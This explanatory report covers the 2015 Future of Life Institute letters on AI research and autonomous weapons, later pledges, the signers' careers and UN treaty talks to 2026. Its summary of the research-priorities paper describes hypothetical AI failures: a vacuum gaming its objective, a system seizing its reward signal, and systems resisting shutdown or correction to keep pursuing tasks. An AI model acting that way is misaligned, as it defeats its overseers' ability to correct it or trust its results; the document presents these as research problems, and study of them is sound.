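# The 2015 Future of Life Institute open letters and the later conduct of AI company founders who signed them

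## The January 2015 letter on AI research and the founders who signed it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). In 2015 it published two open letters on AI. The January letter called for more research on making AI systems reliable and good for society, and the July letter called for a ban on a class of autonomous weapons. Thousands of people signed, including a few who already ran AI companies or later founded them: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and Ilya Sutskever, then a researcher at Google and later a co-founder of OpenAI. The letters and much of what these companies did afterwards are public, so readers can compare them.

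### The conference in Puerto Rico

Five people started FLI in 2014. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists them as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and researchers Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers still ran the organisation in January 2015, according to The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015), and Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking sat on its scientific advisory board.

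FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a programme running from a reception on the evening of 2 January to lunch on 5 January, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* gives the dates as 2–4 January. Tallinn, FLI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk paid for the conference. The organisers excluded the press and barred anyone from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission, so the public record consists of a programme, some slides and a group photograph.

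DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, were closely involved in the project and held three of the eleven seats on the scientific organising committee. Hassabis spoke in the session on how and when people might create human-level AI. Musk spoke in the session on an "intelligence explosion", the hypothesis that a machine able to improve itself would do so faster and faster, and Legg sat on that session's panel. Sutskever and Kent Walker, Google's general counsel, are both in the photograph. Walker was a panellist for the session on law and ethics, whose agenda included military systems.

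The letter came out of this meeting. The organisers circulated it there, according to a participant's entry on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015). FLI announced it on 11 January in Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). Four days later, Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

### What the signers endorsed

The short letter, published in full on the Future of Life Institute's page *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), opens with two paragraphs on the history and promise of AI. It says the field has spent twenty years concentrating on agents that perceive and act, with "remarkable successes" in speech recognition, image classification, translation and other tasks. Once such abilities have commercial value, according to the letter, even small improvements are worth large sums, which encourages more research. The signers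 see "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily" and think it conceivable that disease and poverty could be ended.

The signers make their request in the third paragraph. They write that AI research has so far dealt mostly with techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". They think it is time to work on AI's benefit to society as well as its capability, and they recommend "expanded research" to make sure that "increasingly capable" systems are robust and beneficial. The best-known words of the letter come next: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signers add that there are concrete lines of research people can pursue immediately.

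Those paragraphs do not discuss weapons, extinction, regulation or the behaviour of companies. Some early press reports overstated the letter's content. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) described it as a pledge to coordinate progress in the field safely, and Gizmodo's writer took it for a call for "responsible oversight". The letter contains no pledge and does not mention coordination or oversight.

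### The research priorities document

The signers refer readers to a twelve-page attachment, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), for detail. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, drafted the first version with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, who was then at the Future of Humanity Institute. They thank Hassabis, among others, for feedback. The surviving January version is dated 23 January, twelve days after the letter came out, so the first signers may have seen a slightly different text. The drafters stress that their list gives examples and is far from exhaustive, so signing the letter did not commit anyone to a particular item on it.

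The short-term half begins with economics. Its research questions include when, and in what order, various jobs will become automated, and how that will affect the wages of less skilled workers. They also include which policies, from retraining to a basic income, would help a society with much less work to do, and whether measures such as GDP per head would still be useful in such an economy.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document attached to the letter, also covers law and ethics. It notes that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits", and asks what legal framework would still let the public benefit from the cars. It also asks how a car should weigh a small chance of hurting a person against near-certain and costly damage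 to property, and how the right to privacy should limit what AI systems extract from cameras, phone lines and emails.

The technical part has four headings, each with its own way for a system to go wrong.

Verification means proving that a system satisfies stated formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Engineers had already done this for some ordinary software, including a complete operating-system kernel. Learning systems are harder to verify because they act in environments their designers only partly know. Learning theory's guarantees mostly cover unrealistically simple settings, and even there they require enormous amounts of data. Researchers don't yet know whether guarantees about the parts of an AI system can be combined into a guarantee about the whole.

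Validity concerns whether the stated properties were the right ones ("Did I build the right system?"). Russell, Dewey and Tegmark explain the problem using the form of a verification theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A system with such a proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, where the theorem then guarantees nothing, or if ψ is a poor description of what people wanted. Their example of a badly chosen ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can show that ψ is the right requirement, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

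Security deals with deliberate manipulation by outsiders. One research question is how AI systems in a network should decide which other systems to trust. Another is whether machine learning can detect intrusions and find exploitable flaws in code before attackers do.

Control covers what people can still do once a system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"). Its research questions include how a self-driving car should hand over to a human driver and, more generally, how to allocate scarce human attention to the decisions where it matters most.

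"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the letter, raises several questions about autonomous weapons in its section on law and ethics. Can such weapons comply with humanitarian law? If governments should ban them, as some organisations have proposed, can autonomy be defined precisely enough for a ban, and can the ban be enforced? If they are legal, how should they fit into the chain of command, and what would "meaningful human control" over them mean? Might they make governments more willing to fight, or start wars by accident? The paper does not answer these questions. Its section on control adds only that for vehicles and weapons platforms "it may be desirable" to keep some form of meaningful human control. The paper also raises no objection to military funding of AI research. Two of its examples of promising work on verified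 and secure software are programmes of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, one of them called High Assurance Cyber Military Systems.

The long-term half concerns systems that would learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most mental tasks. The drafters do not predict such systems. They argue that few researchers would confidently call the chance negligible, and that a chance above negligible is enough to justify "a modest investment" in research, just as a small risk of fire justifies insuring a house. (Their warning against confident denial is Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine".)

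The same four headings appear again, with harder problems under them. Systems that rewrite themselves are hard to verify because of a problem that goes back to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A formal system powerful enough for the job cannot, in the obvious way, be used to show that a similar system is reliable. Under validity, the drafters worry that a very capable system trained by reward would seize control of the reward signal, and they suggest research on systems that infer people's values from their behavior. Under security, they propose "containers" for systems that nobody yet trusts.

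The drafters discuss loss of control at the greatest length. They argue that if a system chooses whatever actions best complete its task, staying switched on becomes a goal even though nobody asked for it, because almost any task goes better if the system keeps running. The same holds for acquiring information, resources and freedom of action. Such a system would have reason to resist when its owners tried to shut it down or give it other work. Researchers call systems that do not resist "corrigible", and the drafters consider both theory and experiments on them tractable. They quote a Stanford study plan on the danger that "we could one day lose control of AI systems" to superintelligences. They also quote a 2009 panel of AI researchers who were sceptical of an intelligence explosion overall but still wanted more research on keeping complex systems predictable.

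Later that year Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) published a revised version in *AI Magazine* under the same title. They added to the conclusion that it is "the duty of AI researchers" to see that AI benefits society, and they added to the passage on weapons the question of whether these would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists. The January version would have responsibility for a weapon's actions "distributed" within the chain of command, while the revised one would have it remain with specific human beings. Only Russell, Dewey and Tegmark put their names to the revision, so it would be wrong to hold Musk or Hassabis to a "duty" that was not in the January text.

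### The founders among the signers

*AI Magazine* reprinted the letter in its Winter 2015 issue with the names of just over a hundred of its earliest signers, in the order in which they signed. DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, are sixth, seventh and eighth, and Sutskever and Musk are among the first forty. The journal's citation record lists the three DeepMind founders among the letter's authors, but this is probably a cataloguing error, since the ten "authors" are the first ten signers.

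The 2015 posts in the table come from the booklet of participants in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) and, for Legg and Suleyman, from Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* gives the posts Hassabis took up when he stopped running Google DeepMind in August 2026. Suleyman's later title comes from Futurism's report on the institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence, which neither he nor Musk signed. Posts dated 2025 in the last column may have changed since.

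| Signer | Post in January 2015 | AI companies founded or led | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Vice president of engineering, Google DeepMind | DeepMind (2010), Isomorphic Labs (2021) | Chairman of Google DeepMind, chief scientist of Alphabet and head of Isomorphic Labs, since August 2026 |
| Shane Legg | AI researcher, Google DeepMind | DeepMind (2010) | Chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind (as of 2025) |
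| Mustafa Suleyman | Head of applied AI, Google DeepMind | DeepMind (2010), Inflection AI (2022), Microsoft AI (from 2024) | Chief executive of Microsoft AI (as of late 2025) |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla Motors | OpenAI (2015), xAI (2023) | Chief executive of Tesla and of SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Research scientist, Google | OpenAI (2015), Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, since July 2025 |

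DeepMind was the only AI company in the third column that existed when the letter came out. It was more than four years old and had belonged to Google for a year, so its founders could immediately begin the research they were recommending. OpenAI was founded eleven months later, in December 2015, and Inflection, xAI and Safe Superintelligence followed seven to nine years after the letter. Musk and Sutskever signed as individuals and had other jobs at the time.

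Other signers included Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory; Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of the AI start-up Vicarious; and Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia.

Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI and runs it, and Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and runs it, are not among the early signers listed in *AI Magazine* or the prominent ones on FLI's page. FLI's booklet does not list them among the conference guests either. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, quoted Altman as saying that in President Obama's place he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to research on AI safety, which shows his interest in the subject but not that he signed the letter. Either man could have added his name later, among the thousands on the full online list. The published selections cannot show whether they did, or whether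 any later founder who was unknown in 2015 signed. It is safest to treat neither Altman nor Amodei as a signer.

### How many people signed, and how FLI checked them

Published signature counts range from about 70 to more than 11,000, but they are consistent when arranged by date. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre that had helped to fund the conference, reports over 70 signers on 11 January. The Register reported more than 150 a day later. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted more than 4,000 by 18 January, and nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* went to press for its winter issue.

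FLI's own page gives two totals for the letter's signatories. The counter at the top shows 11,251, while a sentence above the list of prominent names puts the total at "over 8,000". That sentence was probably correct when it was written and wasn't updated as more people signed. The page is also dated 28 October 2015, nine months after the letter, and FLI's page on the January conference has an October date too. Both dates probably record a move to a new website.

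Anyone could sign the letter online. A Gizmodo writer did so in the first days and told readers where to do the same. The editors of *AI Magazine* found signers who described themselves as filmmakers, health-care workers and students, as well as computer scientists. The total number of signatures therefore measures public support and is weak evidence of expert opinion.

The Future of Life Institute now says that it confirms every published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each one. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has contacted the person directly or the person has publicly declared having signed. Its checks may well have been looser in 2015, when it was a volunteer group that received 4,000 names in a week. Looser checks would hardly matter for the five founders, because four of them had a part in the conference programme or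 its organising committee, the fifth attended, and all five appear in the early list of signatories that a scholarly journal printed.

### What the wording asks of a company

The January letter provides little basis for judging its signers' later conduct. It specifies no sum of money, no share of a company's staff or computing power, and no deadline, and it is not addressed to anyone in particular. The signers "recommend" research but do not commit to doing any. A critic can therefore show at most that a signer's company acted against advice the signer had publicly endorsed, not that it broke a promise made in the letter.

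That can still be tested, because the advice has some content. The research must be of the kind the attachment describes, which is broad but does not cover everything a company might call safety. It includes work on keeping a system open to correction, but not work on making a model faster. The research is also to be "expanded". The letter ties it to "increasingly capable" systems, so the fairer reading is that the research should grow as systems become more capable. A weaker reading is possible, since the drafters asked for only a modest investment, but almost anything would satisfy it, because very few people worked on these problems in 2015 and a company that began from nothing could only add to the total. On the fairer reading, a company follows the letter if it funds sustained work on the listed problems and expands that work as its systems become more powerful, and goes against it if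 it does no such work or winds it down while capability rises.

This test does not cover some common complaints about AI companies. Rapid progress is not a breach, because the signers welcomed progress and asked nobody to slow down. Releasing a system that misbehaves is harder to judge. It conflicts with the phrase "must do what we want them to do", but that phrase describes the aim of the research, and the letter sets no standard that a product must meet before release. Secrecy is not a breach either, although outsiders can credit a company only for research they can see.

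The January letter sets no limits on military work, and its attachment treats the legality of autonomous weapons as an open question. A signer could therefore sell AI to an army without contradicting the letter. Any standard for judging the signers' military work has to come from the July letter and from later promises by some of the same people, such as the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

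## The July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons and the promises that followed

The January letter set no limits on military work. Six months later, many of the same people signed a second letter, about autonomous weapons. GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) credits the idea to Stuart Russell, who had also drafted the January letter's research priorities. In April 2015 Russell had spoken at a meeting of governments on these weapons, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the new letter was supposed to "help move the UN talks along". Walsh released it on 28 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires, and FLI hosted it and managed the signatures.

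### The argument of the July letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is four paragraphs long and begins by defining autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit certain criteria and kills them. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles, even missiles that steer themselves for a thousand kilometres, because people make all the targeting decisions for them.

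Next comes a forecast. The signers write that armies could deploy such weapons "within years, not decades", in practice if not legally.

Most of the argument is in the second paragraph. The signers mention a dispute over whether replacing soldiers with machines is good because it spares the owner's troops or bad because it makes going to war easier. They don't try to resolve it. The key question for them is whether to start a global arms race, which they call "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons. Unlike nuclear weapons, these need no costly or rare materials, so the signers expect every significant power to be able to mass-produce them, making them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They argue that such cheap weapons would soon reach the black market and then terrorists, dictators and warlords, who would find them ideal for assassinating people,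 subduing a population or killing members of a particular ethnic group. The signers conclude that a military AI arms race would not benefit humanity.

This reasoning holds even if autonomous weapons are accurate. If anything, better technology strengthens it, since a reliable assassin drone is more useful to a warlord than an unreliable one. The reasoning depends on two predictions, that rival powers would follow the first power to develop the weapons and that the weapons would then spread as rifles have. The signers support the second prediction with their point about materials but offer no evidence for the first.

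The third paragraph compares AI researchers with chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and who broadly supported the treaties against them. The signers add that most physicists supported the bans on nuclear weapons in space and on blinding lasers. They say most AI researchers likewise "have no interest in building AI weapons" and don't want others to provoke a public backlash against the field by building them. The paragraph describes what researchers want but contains no promise to turn such work down.

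In the last sentence, the signers call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They do not define "offensive" or "meaningful human control", and it isn't clear what "beyond meaningful human control" adds. An autonomous weapon already acts without human intervention, so the phrase may only repeat the definition, and the ban would then cover every offensive autonomous weapon. It may also narrow the ban to permit a weapon that chooses its own targets while a commander limits where and for how long it searches and can call it back. The quadcopter example favours the broader reading, because somebody must have chosen that drone's criteria beforehand, and the signers still treat it as acting without human intervention.

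The signers don't object to military AI as such. They write that AI can make battlefields safer for people, especially civilians, "without creating new tools for killing people", and the only remedy they propose is a ban on one class of weapon. Some of their phrases are broader than the ban, above all "military AI arms race", and a critic could quote these against a signer whose company sells any AI to an army.

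### Two objections from 2015

In The Conversation on the day of the release, Walsh addressed the objection that such a ban could not be enforced, and conceded much of it. A ban would not stop people from developing the technology, Walsh wrote, since a few lines of code would turn a self-driving car into a weapon. It would instead aim to create enough stigma and consequences that regular armies would be unlikely to use such weapons. Walsh cited the UN protocol on blinding lasers, in force since 1998, as a precedent. The technology still exists, and doctors use it to correct eyesight, but no arms manufacturer sells blinding lasers. Terrorists would ignore a ban, Walsh argued, but they would have to develop the weapons themselves because they could not buy them. Walsh added that armies could still use any defensive technology they liked.

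The laser precedent is weaker than Walsh makes it sound. A blinding laser is a distinct device that an inspector can recognise. A drone that waits for a person's approval and one that does not may differ only in their software, and an army could switch from one to the other overnight. The signers argue that low cost makes these weapons so dangerous, but it also makes a ban harder to police. Walsh's reply works best for regular armies and established manufacturers, which have something to lose from stigma.

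The other objection was that machines might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, because a machine does not panic or take revenge. The journalist Evan Ackerman made this case in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that summer. He argued that no ban would keep the technology out of people's hands, so engineers should try to make armed robots ethical. Russell, Walsh and FLI's Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine. They found his position inconsistent because it assumes both that the trained soldiers of law-abiding states follow the laws of war so badly that robots would do better, and that dictators and terrorists would take care to program their robots to obey those laws. Their reply is a good one if the weapons spread as the letter predicts. It doesn't settle whether a careful army would kill fewer civilians with them, but the letter's case for a ban doesn't depend on that question.

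### Who signed in 2015

FLI listed the AI and robotics researchers who signed the July letter separately from "other endorsers", so its totals are a better guide to expert opinion than those of the January letter. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* reproduces an early count of 15,178 signers, including 2,274 researchers. A later handout from Stop Killer Robots (2015), the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, lists 20,171 signers, including 2,981 researchers. Researchers made up about 15 per cent both times. The counter on FLI's page has since reached 34,378.

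Hassabis signed as a researcher, along with 21 of DeepMind's engineers, developers and research scientists, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). Musk is among the other endorsers, as are Stephen Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

The evidence that Suleyman signed is also good. Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots* reprints FLI's page with its list of notable signers, which includes Suleyman as DeepMind's co-founder and head of applied AI. ITPro's *Elon Musk and 115 robotics experts write to the UN* also describes Musk and Suleyman as veterans of the 2015 letter.

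Later accounts often include Legg among the July signers, perhaps because all three DeepMind founders signed the January letter, but the published selections of signers name neither him nor Sutskever. Those selections cover a few dozen of more than 20,000 people, so either man may have signed. The evidence is too weak to hold either of them to the July letter.

### The 2017 letter to the United Nations

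In December 2016 the members of the CCW agreed to begin formal discussions of autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts. The group's first meeting was due on 21 August 2017, but it was cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions. Walsh released a new letter at that time, signed by 116 founders and executives from 26 countries.

The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) asks the convention's members to work hard at preventing an arms race, to protect civilians from misuse of autonomous weapons, and to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The signers describe themselves as "companies building the technologies" that others might turn into such weapons, and say they feel "especially responsible" for raising the alarm. They also offer technical advice from their engineers.

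The 2017 letter does not contain the word "ban." FLI's own report, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017), nevertheless presented it as a demand for one, as did most of the press. *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (Morris, 2017) noted that the letter was "more circumspect" than the accompanying press release, which did call for an international ban. A founder who signed only the 2017 letter therefore endorsed less than the July 2015 signers had, although the 2017 signers spoke for companies and the 2015 signers spoke for themselves.

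Press reports also disagree about who signed for DeepMind, with some naming only Suleyman and others naming both Suleyman and Hassabis. The list changed from Suleyman alone in an early copy of *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, preserved among the Dutch government's official publications, to "Demis Hassabis & Mustafa Suleyman" in the versions on FLI's site and in a later document from Stop Killer Robots (2017). Both versions list Musk as the founder of SpaceX and co-founder of Tesla. Neither includes Legg or Sutskever, and the list is short enough to conclude that they did not sign.

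### The 2018 pledge

In July 2018 FLI published a text in which the signers also made a promise about their own conduct. Until then they had only made requests of governments.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* says that people should never leave "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. It gives a moral reason, that machines would take lives for which others, or nobody, would be culpable, and a practical one, that the weapons would destabilise every country. It calls on governments to create norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Since such laws do not yet exist, the signers promise to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons.

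Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, counted more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals as signatories at the launch. Google DeepMind is first on the list of organisations. Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Musk are the first four individuals, followed by Jeff Dean, who then headed Google's AI research.

Someone who asks for a ban on a weapon can build it in the meantime without breaking their word, just as a person may campaign for higher taxes and pay only what the law requires. They could still be accused of hypocrisy, especially if they had warned that the first to push ahead would start an arms race. After 2018, Musk and the DeepMind founders could face the more serious charge of breaking a promise, because they had promised to abstain whatever governments did.

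| | July letter (2015) | Letter to the UN (2017) | 2018 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons at issue | Offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Lethal autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| Request to governments | A ban | A way to prevent an arms race and protect civilians | Norms, regulations and laws against the weapons |
| Signers' promise about their own conduct | None | None | To neither participate in nor support their development, manufacture, trade or use |
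| Hassabis | Signed | Signed (added to the first list) | Signed |
| Suleyman | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Legg | Unconfirmed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Musk | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Sutskever | Unconfirmed | Did not sign | Unconfirmed |
| DeepMind | Staff signed as individuals | Two founders signed for it | Signed as an organisation |

The pledge has no end date, no procedure for withdrawing and no one to enforce it. It also leaves two things uncertain.

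DeepMind signed the 2018 pledge as a company, but Google, SpaceX, Tesla and OpenAI did not. As a subsidiary, DeepMind could not commit its parent. Google's own weapons pledge was separate, and was part of its AI Principles until Google removed it in February 2025. Musk signed as an individual, but the promise still covers what he does in his job. A chief executive who approves a contract to build a lethal autonomous weapon participates in its development, whether or not the company signed.

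It is also unclear how far "support" extends. At its narrowest, it means knowingly helping with a particular weapon. It could also include selling a general-purpose model to an army that is free to put it into such a weapon. The text does not specify which meaning applies, but "support" must cover something that "participate in" does not. A signer who sells general tools and never asks what the buyer does with them is therefore relying on a lenient reading of the word.

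Even read broadly, the pledge allows much military work. Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* noted at the time that DeepMind could still work for the armed forces, and could even use its neural networks to classify military images, although such work helps an army become more lethal.

### Human control and human judgment

The Pentagon's policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012, before any of the letters, and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon much as the July letter does, as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not prohibit such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review some proposed weapons.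 Defense One described the directive as requiring human involvement in any decision about taking a life, which is accurate only if "involvement" includes decisions made well before the weapon found its target.

That possibility is the main difference between the two standards. "Control" naturally means that a person can affect what the weapon does while it is operating, but a person can exercise judgment beforehand. Suppose an officer studies an area, concludes that only enemy vehicles are there, and releases a weapon that will choose among them. The officer has exercised judgment, perhaps very good judgment, but has little control over which vehicle the weapon hits or over what happens if a school bus arrives.

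The adjectives also differ. "Appropriate" allows the amount of judgment to vary with the weapon and the situation, and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. "Meaningful" suggests a minimum for every weapon, though nobody has agreed what it is. The phrase "meaningful human control" has spread anyway. *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (Meyer, 2018) reports that the South Korean university KAIST promised not to research "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" after dozens of AI and robotics experts boycotted it over its work with a defence firm. The International Committee of the Red Cross still uses the phrase in its calls for a treaty.

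A weapon could therefore pass the Pentagon's review and still be one that the July signers wanted governments to ban. A company that assures the public that its military customer follows Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons has not shown that the weapon meets the letter's standard.

### Four test cases

Applying the texts to particular systems makes their limits easier to see.

Neither the July letter nor the 2018 pledge covers a model that drafts documents such as budgets or maintenance schedules for an army, because that work selects no targets. The pledge could apply if the documents are design specifications for a lethal autonomous weapon, since a company that knowingly supplies the model for that purpose supports the weapon's development.

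The pledge does not cover a model that proposes targets for a person to approve. In FLI's release on the pledge, Conn explains that a lethal autonomous weapon is one where "no person makes the final decision to authorize lethal force", and here a person does make that decision. The July letter is slightly less clear. It exempts weapons for which people make *all* targeting decisions, and a model that reduces ten thousand people to a list of ten has arguably made some of those decisions. But a person who can reject a name is still intervening, so the better reading is that the July letter permits the system too.

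That conclusion assumes the approval is genuine. If an officer has a few seconds for each name and accepts nearly all of them, the machine is choosing the targets and the officer is only signing off on them. The word "meaningful" was presumably meant to exclude this. The company that sold the model may be unable to find out how its customer staffs the approval step, so its contract terms and its access to information matter as much as the model's design.

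Whether a drone swarm launched by a spoken order is an autonomous weapon in the July letter's sense depends on what the order leaves to the drones. If the operator tells them to fly to a ridge and wait, and later confirms each target, a person is making the targeting decisions. If the operator tells them to destroy any enemy forces they find beyond the ridge, the swarm selects and engages targets by itself and closely resembles the letter's quadcopter. The spoken order does not change this, since somebody has to launch every weapon.

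Suppose a company writes only the software that turns speech into commands for such a swarm, as a later Pentagon contest invited companies to do. The July letter places no duty on that company, because its signers wanted governments to ban the weapon, and no government has. The 2018 pledge does apply to any of its signers who run the company, because they would be helping to develop a lethal autonomous weapon even though someone else builds the drones and supplies the explosives.

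An automatic missile-defence system picks its targets and fires without human intervention, because incoming missiles can arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. That makes it an autonomous weapon under the July letter's definition, but the signers want to ban only offensive ones. Conn argues that the pledge doesn't cover such systems either, because "lethal" implies killing a human and they only defend against other weapons.

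The two routes lead to different conclusions if the same battery fires automatically at an aircraft with a crew. The July letter would probably permit this, because the battery is still defending. But the battery would also be killing people without anyone having decided to kill them, which the 2018 signers promised to have no part in.

### Where the treaty stands

The July signers wanted governments to act, and governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW ever since. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes the convention, adopted in 1980, as a framework with five protocols, each setting rules for one category of weapon. The protocol on blinding lasers, Walsh's precedent, is one of the five, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could become the sixth. But the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus,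 so any one of them can block a treaty.

Support has grown considerably. Nineteen states wanted an outright ban at the end of 2016, according to Conn, and 26, including China, had endorsed some form of ban by the time of the 2018 pledge. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is a weaker measure because it includes states that are only open to negotiating binding rules, which need not amount to a ban.

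In 2023 the members asked their expert group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group would write possible rules, and the members would decide later whether to make them binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a "rolling text" from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil declared in September 2025, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view.

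The group finished its text in Geneva on 5 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. All 128 states joined the consensus, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026), so neither the United States nor Russia blocked it. The text is non-binding, as The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes, so they had little reason to block it.

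The harder decision, whether to negotiate a treaty, fell to the convention's review conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, saw evidence of broad political support in a UN vote on 29 October, when 163 countries backed a resolution on the subject, though that vote did not need consensus.

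The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the weapons. The members instead gave the expert group two more years to work out an international instrument. They will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted.

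Swiss officials, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, described it similarly. The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. The Swiss have a point, since the group must now produce an instrument, whereas before it only had to formulate elements. But the two governments that resisted a treaty in November can do so again in 2028 under the same rule.

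More than eleven years after the July letter, no treaty bans the weapons it describes. The 2018 signers said they were binding themselves because there were no laws against such weapons. That reason still holds, and will at least until the expert group finishes its work in 2028.

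## Safety research at OpenAI and xAI

Anyone with money or staff could act on the January letter's advice, whereas a weapons treaty needs governments. Musk acted on it by giving FLI $10 million on 15 January 2015, the only sum that a founder tied directly to the letter. He later helped found two AI companies, OpenAI (with Sutskever) and xAI, where the same advice applied to his own business.

### Musk's gift and the grants it paid for

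*Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reprints FLI's announcement, in which Musk said of the leading researchers who were calling AI safety important, "I agree with them". Most of the $10M was for technical research, and the rest was for related work in economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015).

*Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, gives the fullest account of how FLI chose the grants and explains why Open Philanthropy added its own money. FLI set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for a first round of grants and invited proposals for research projects and for new centres on policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 teams applied. AI experts reviewed the initial applications, FLI selected some for a second round, and a panel settled the awards in late June. Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic, was one of the technical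 advisers who helped Open Philanthropy read the applications. Open Philanthropy decided that $6 million would leave too many good proposals unfunded, and gave another $1,186,000.

That brought the first round to about $7 million for 37 projects. FLI kept Musk's remaining $4 million for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. The summaries in Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* stay close to the list of problems attached to the January letter:

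- Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, wanted systems to allow for "unknown unknowns", features of the world that their designers had not anticipated. Such a system would first rule out unsafe actions, and ask people for help, before trying to do its task well.
- Owain Evans worked on inferring what people value from what they choose. Existing methods assumed that people choose perfectly, so they would take a procrastinator's delays for a real preference. Evans planned algorithms that allow for such lapses.
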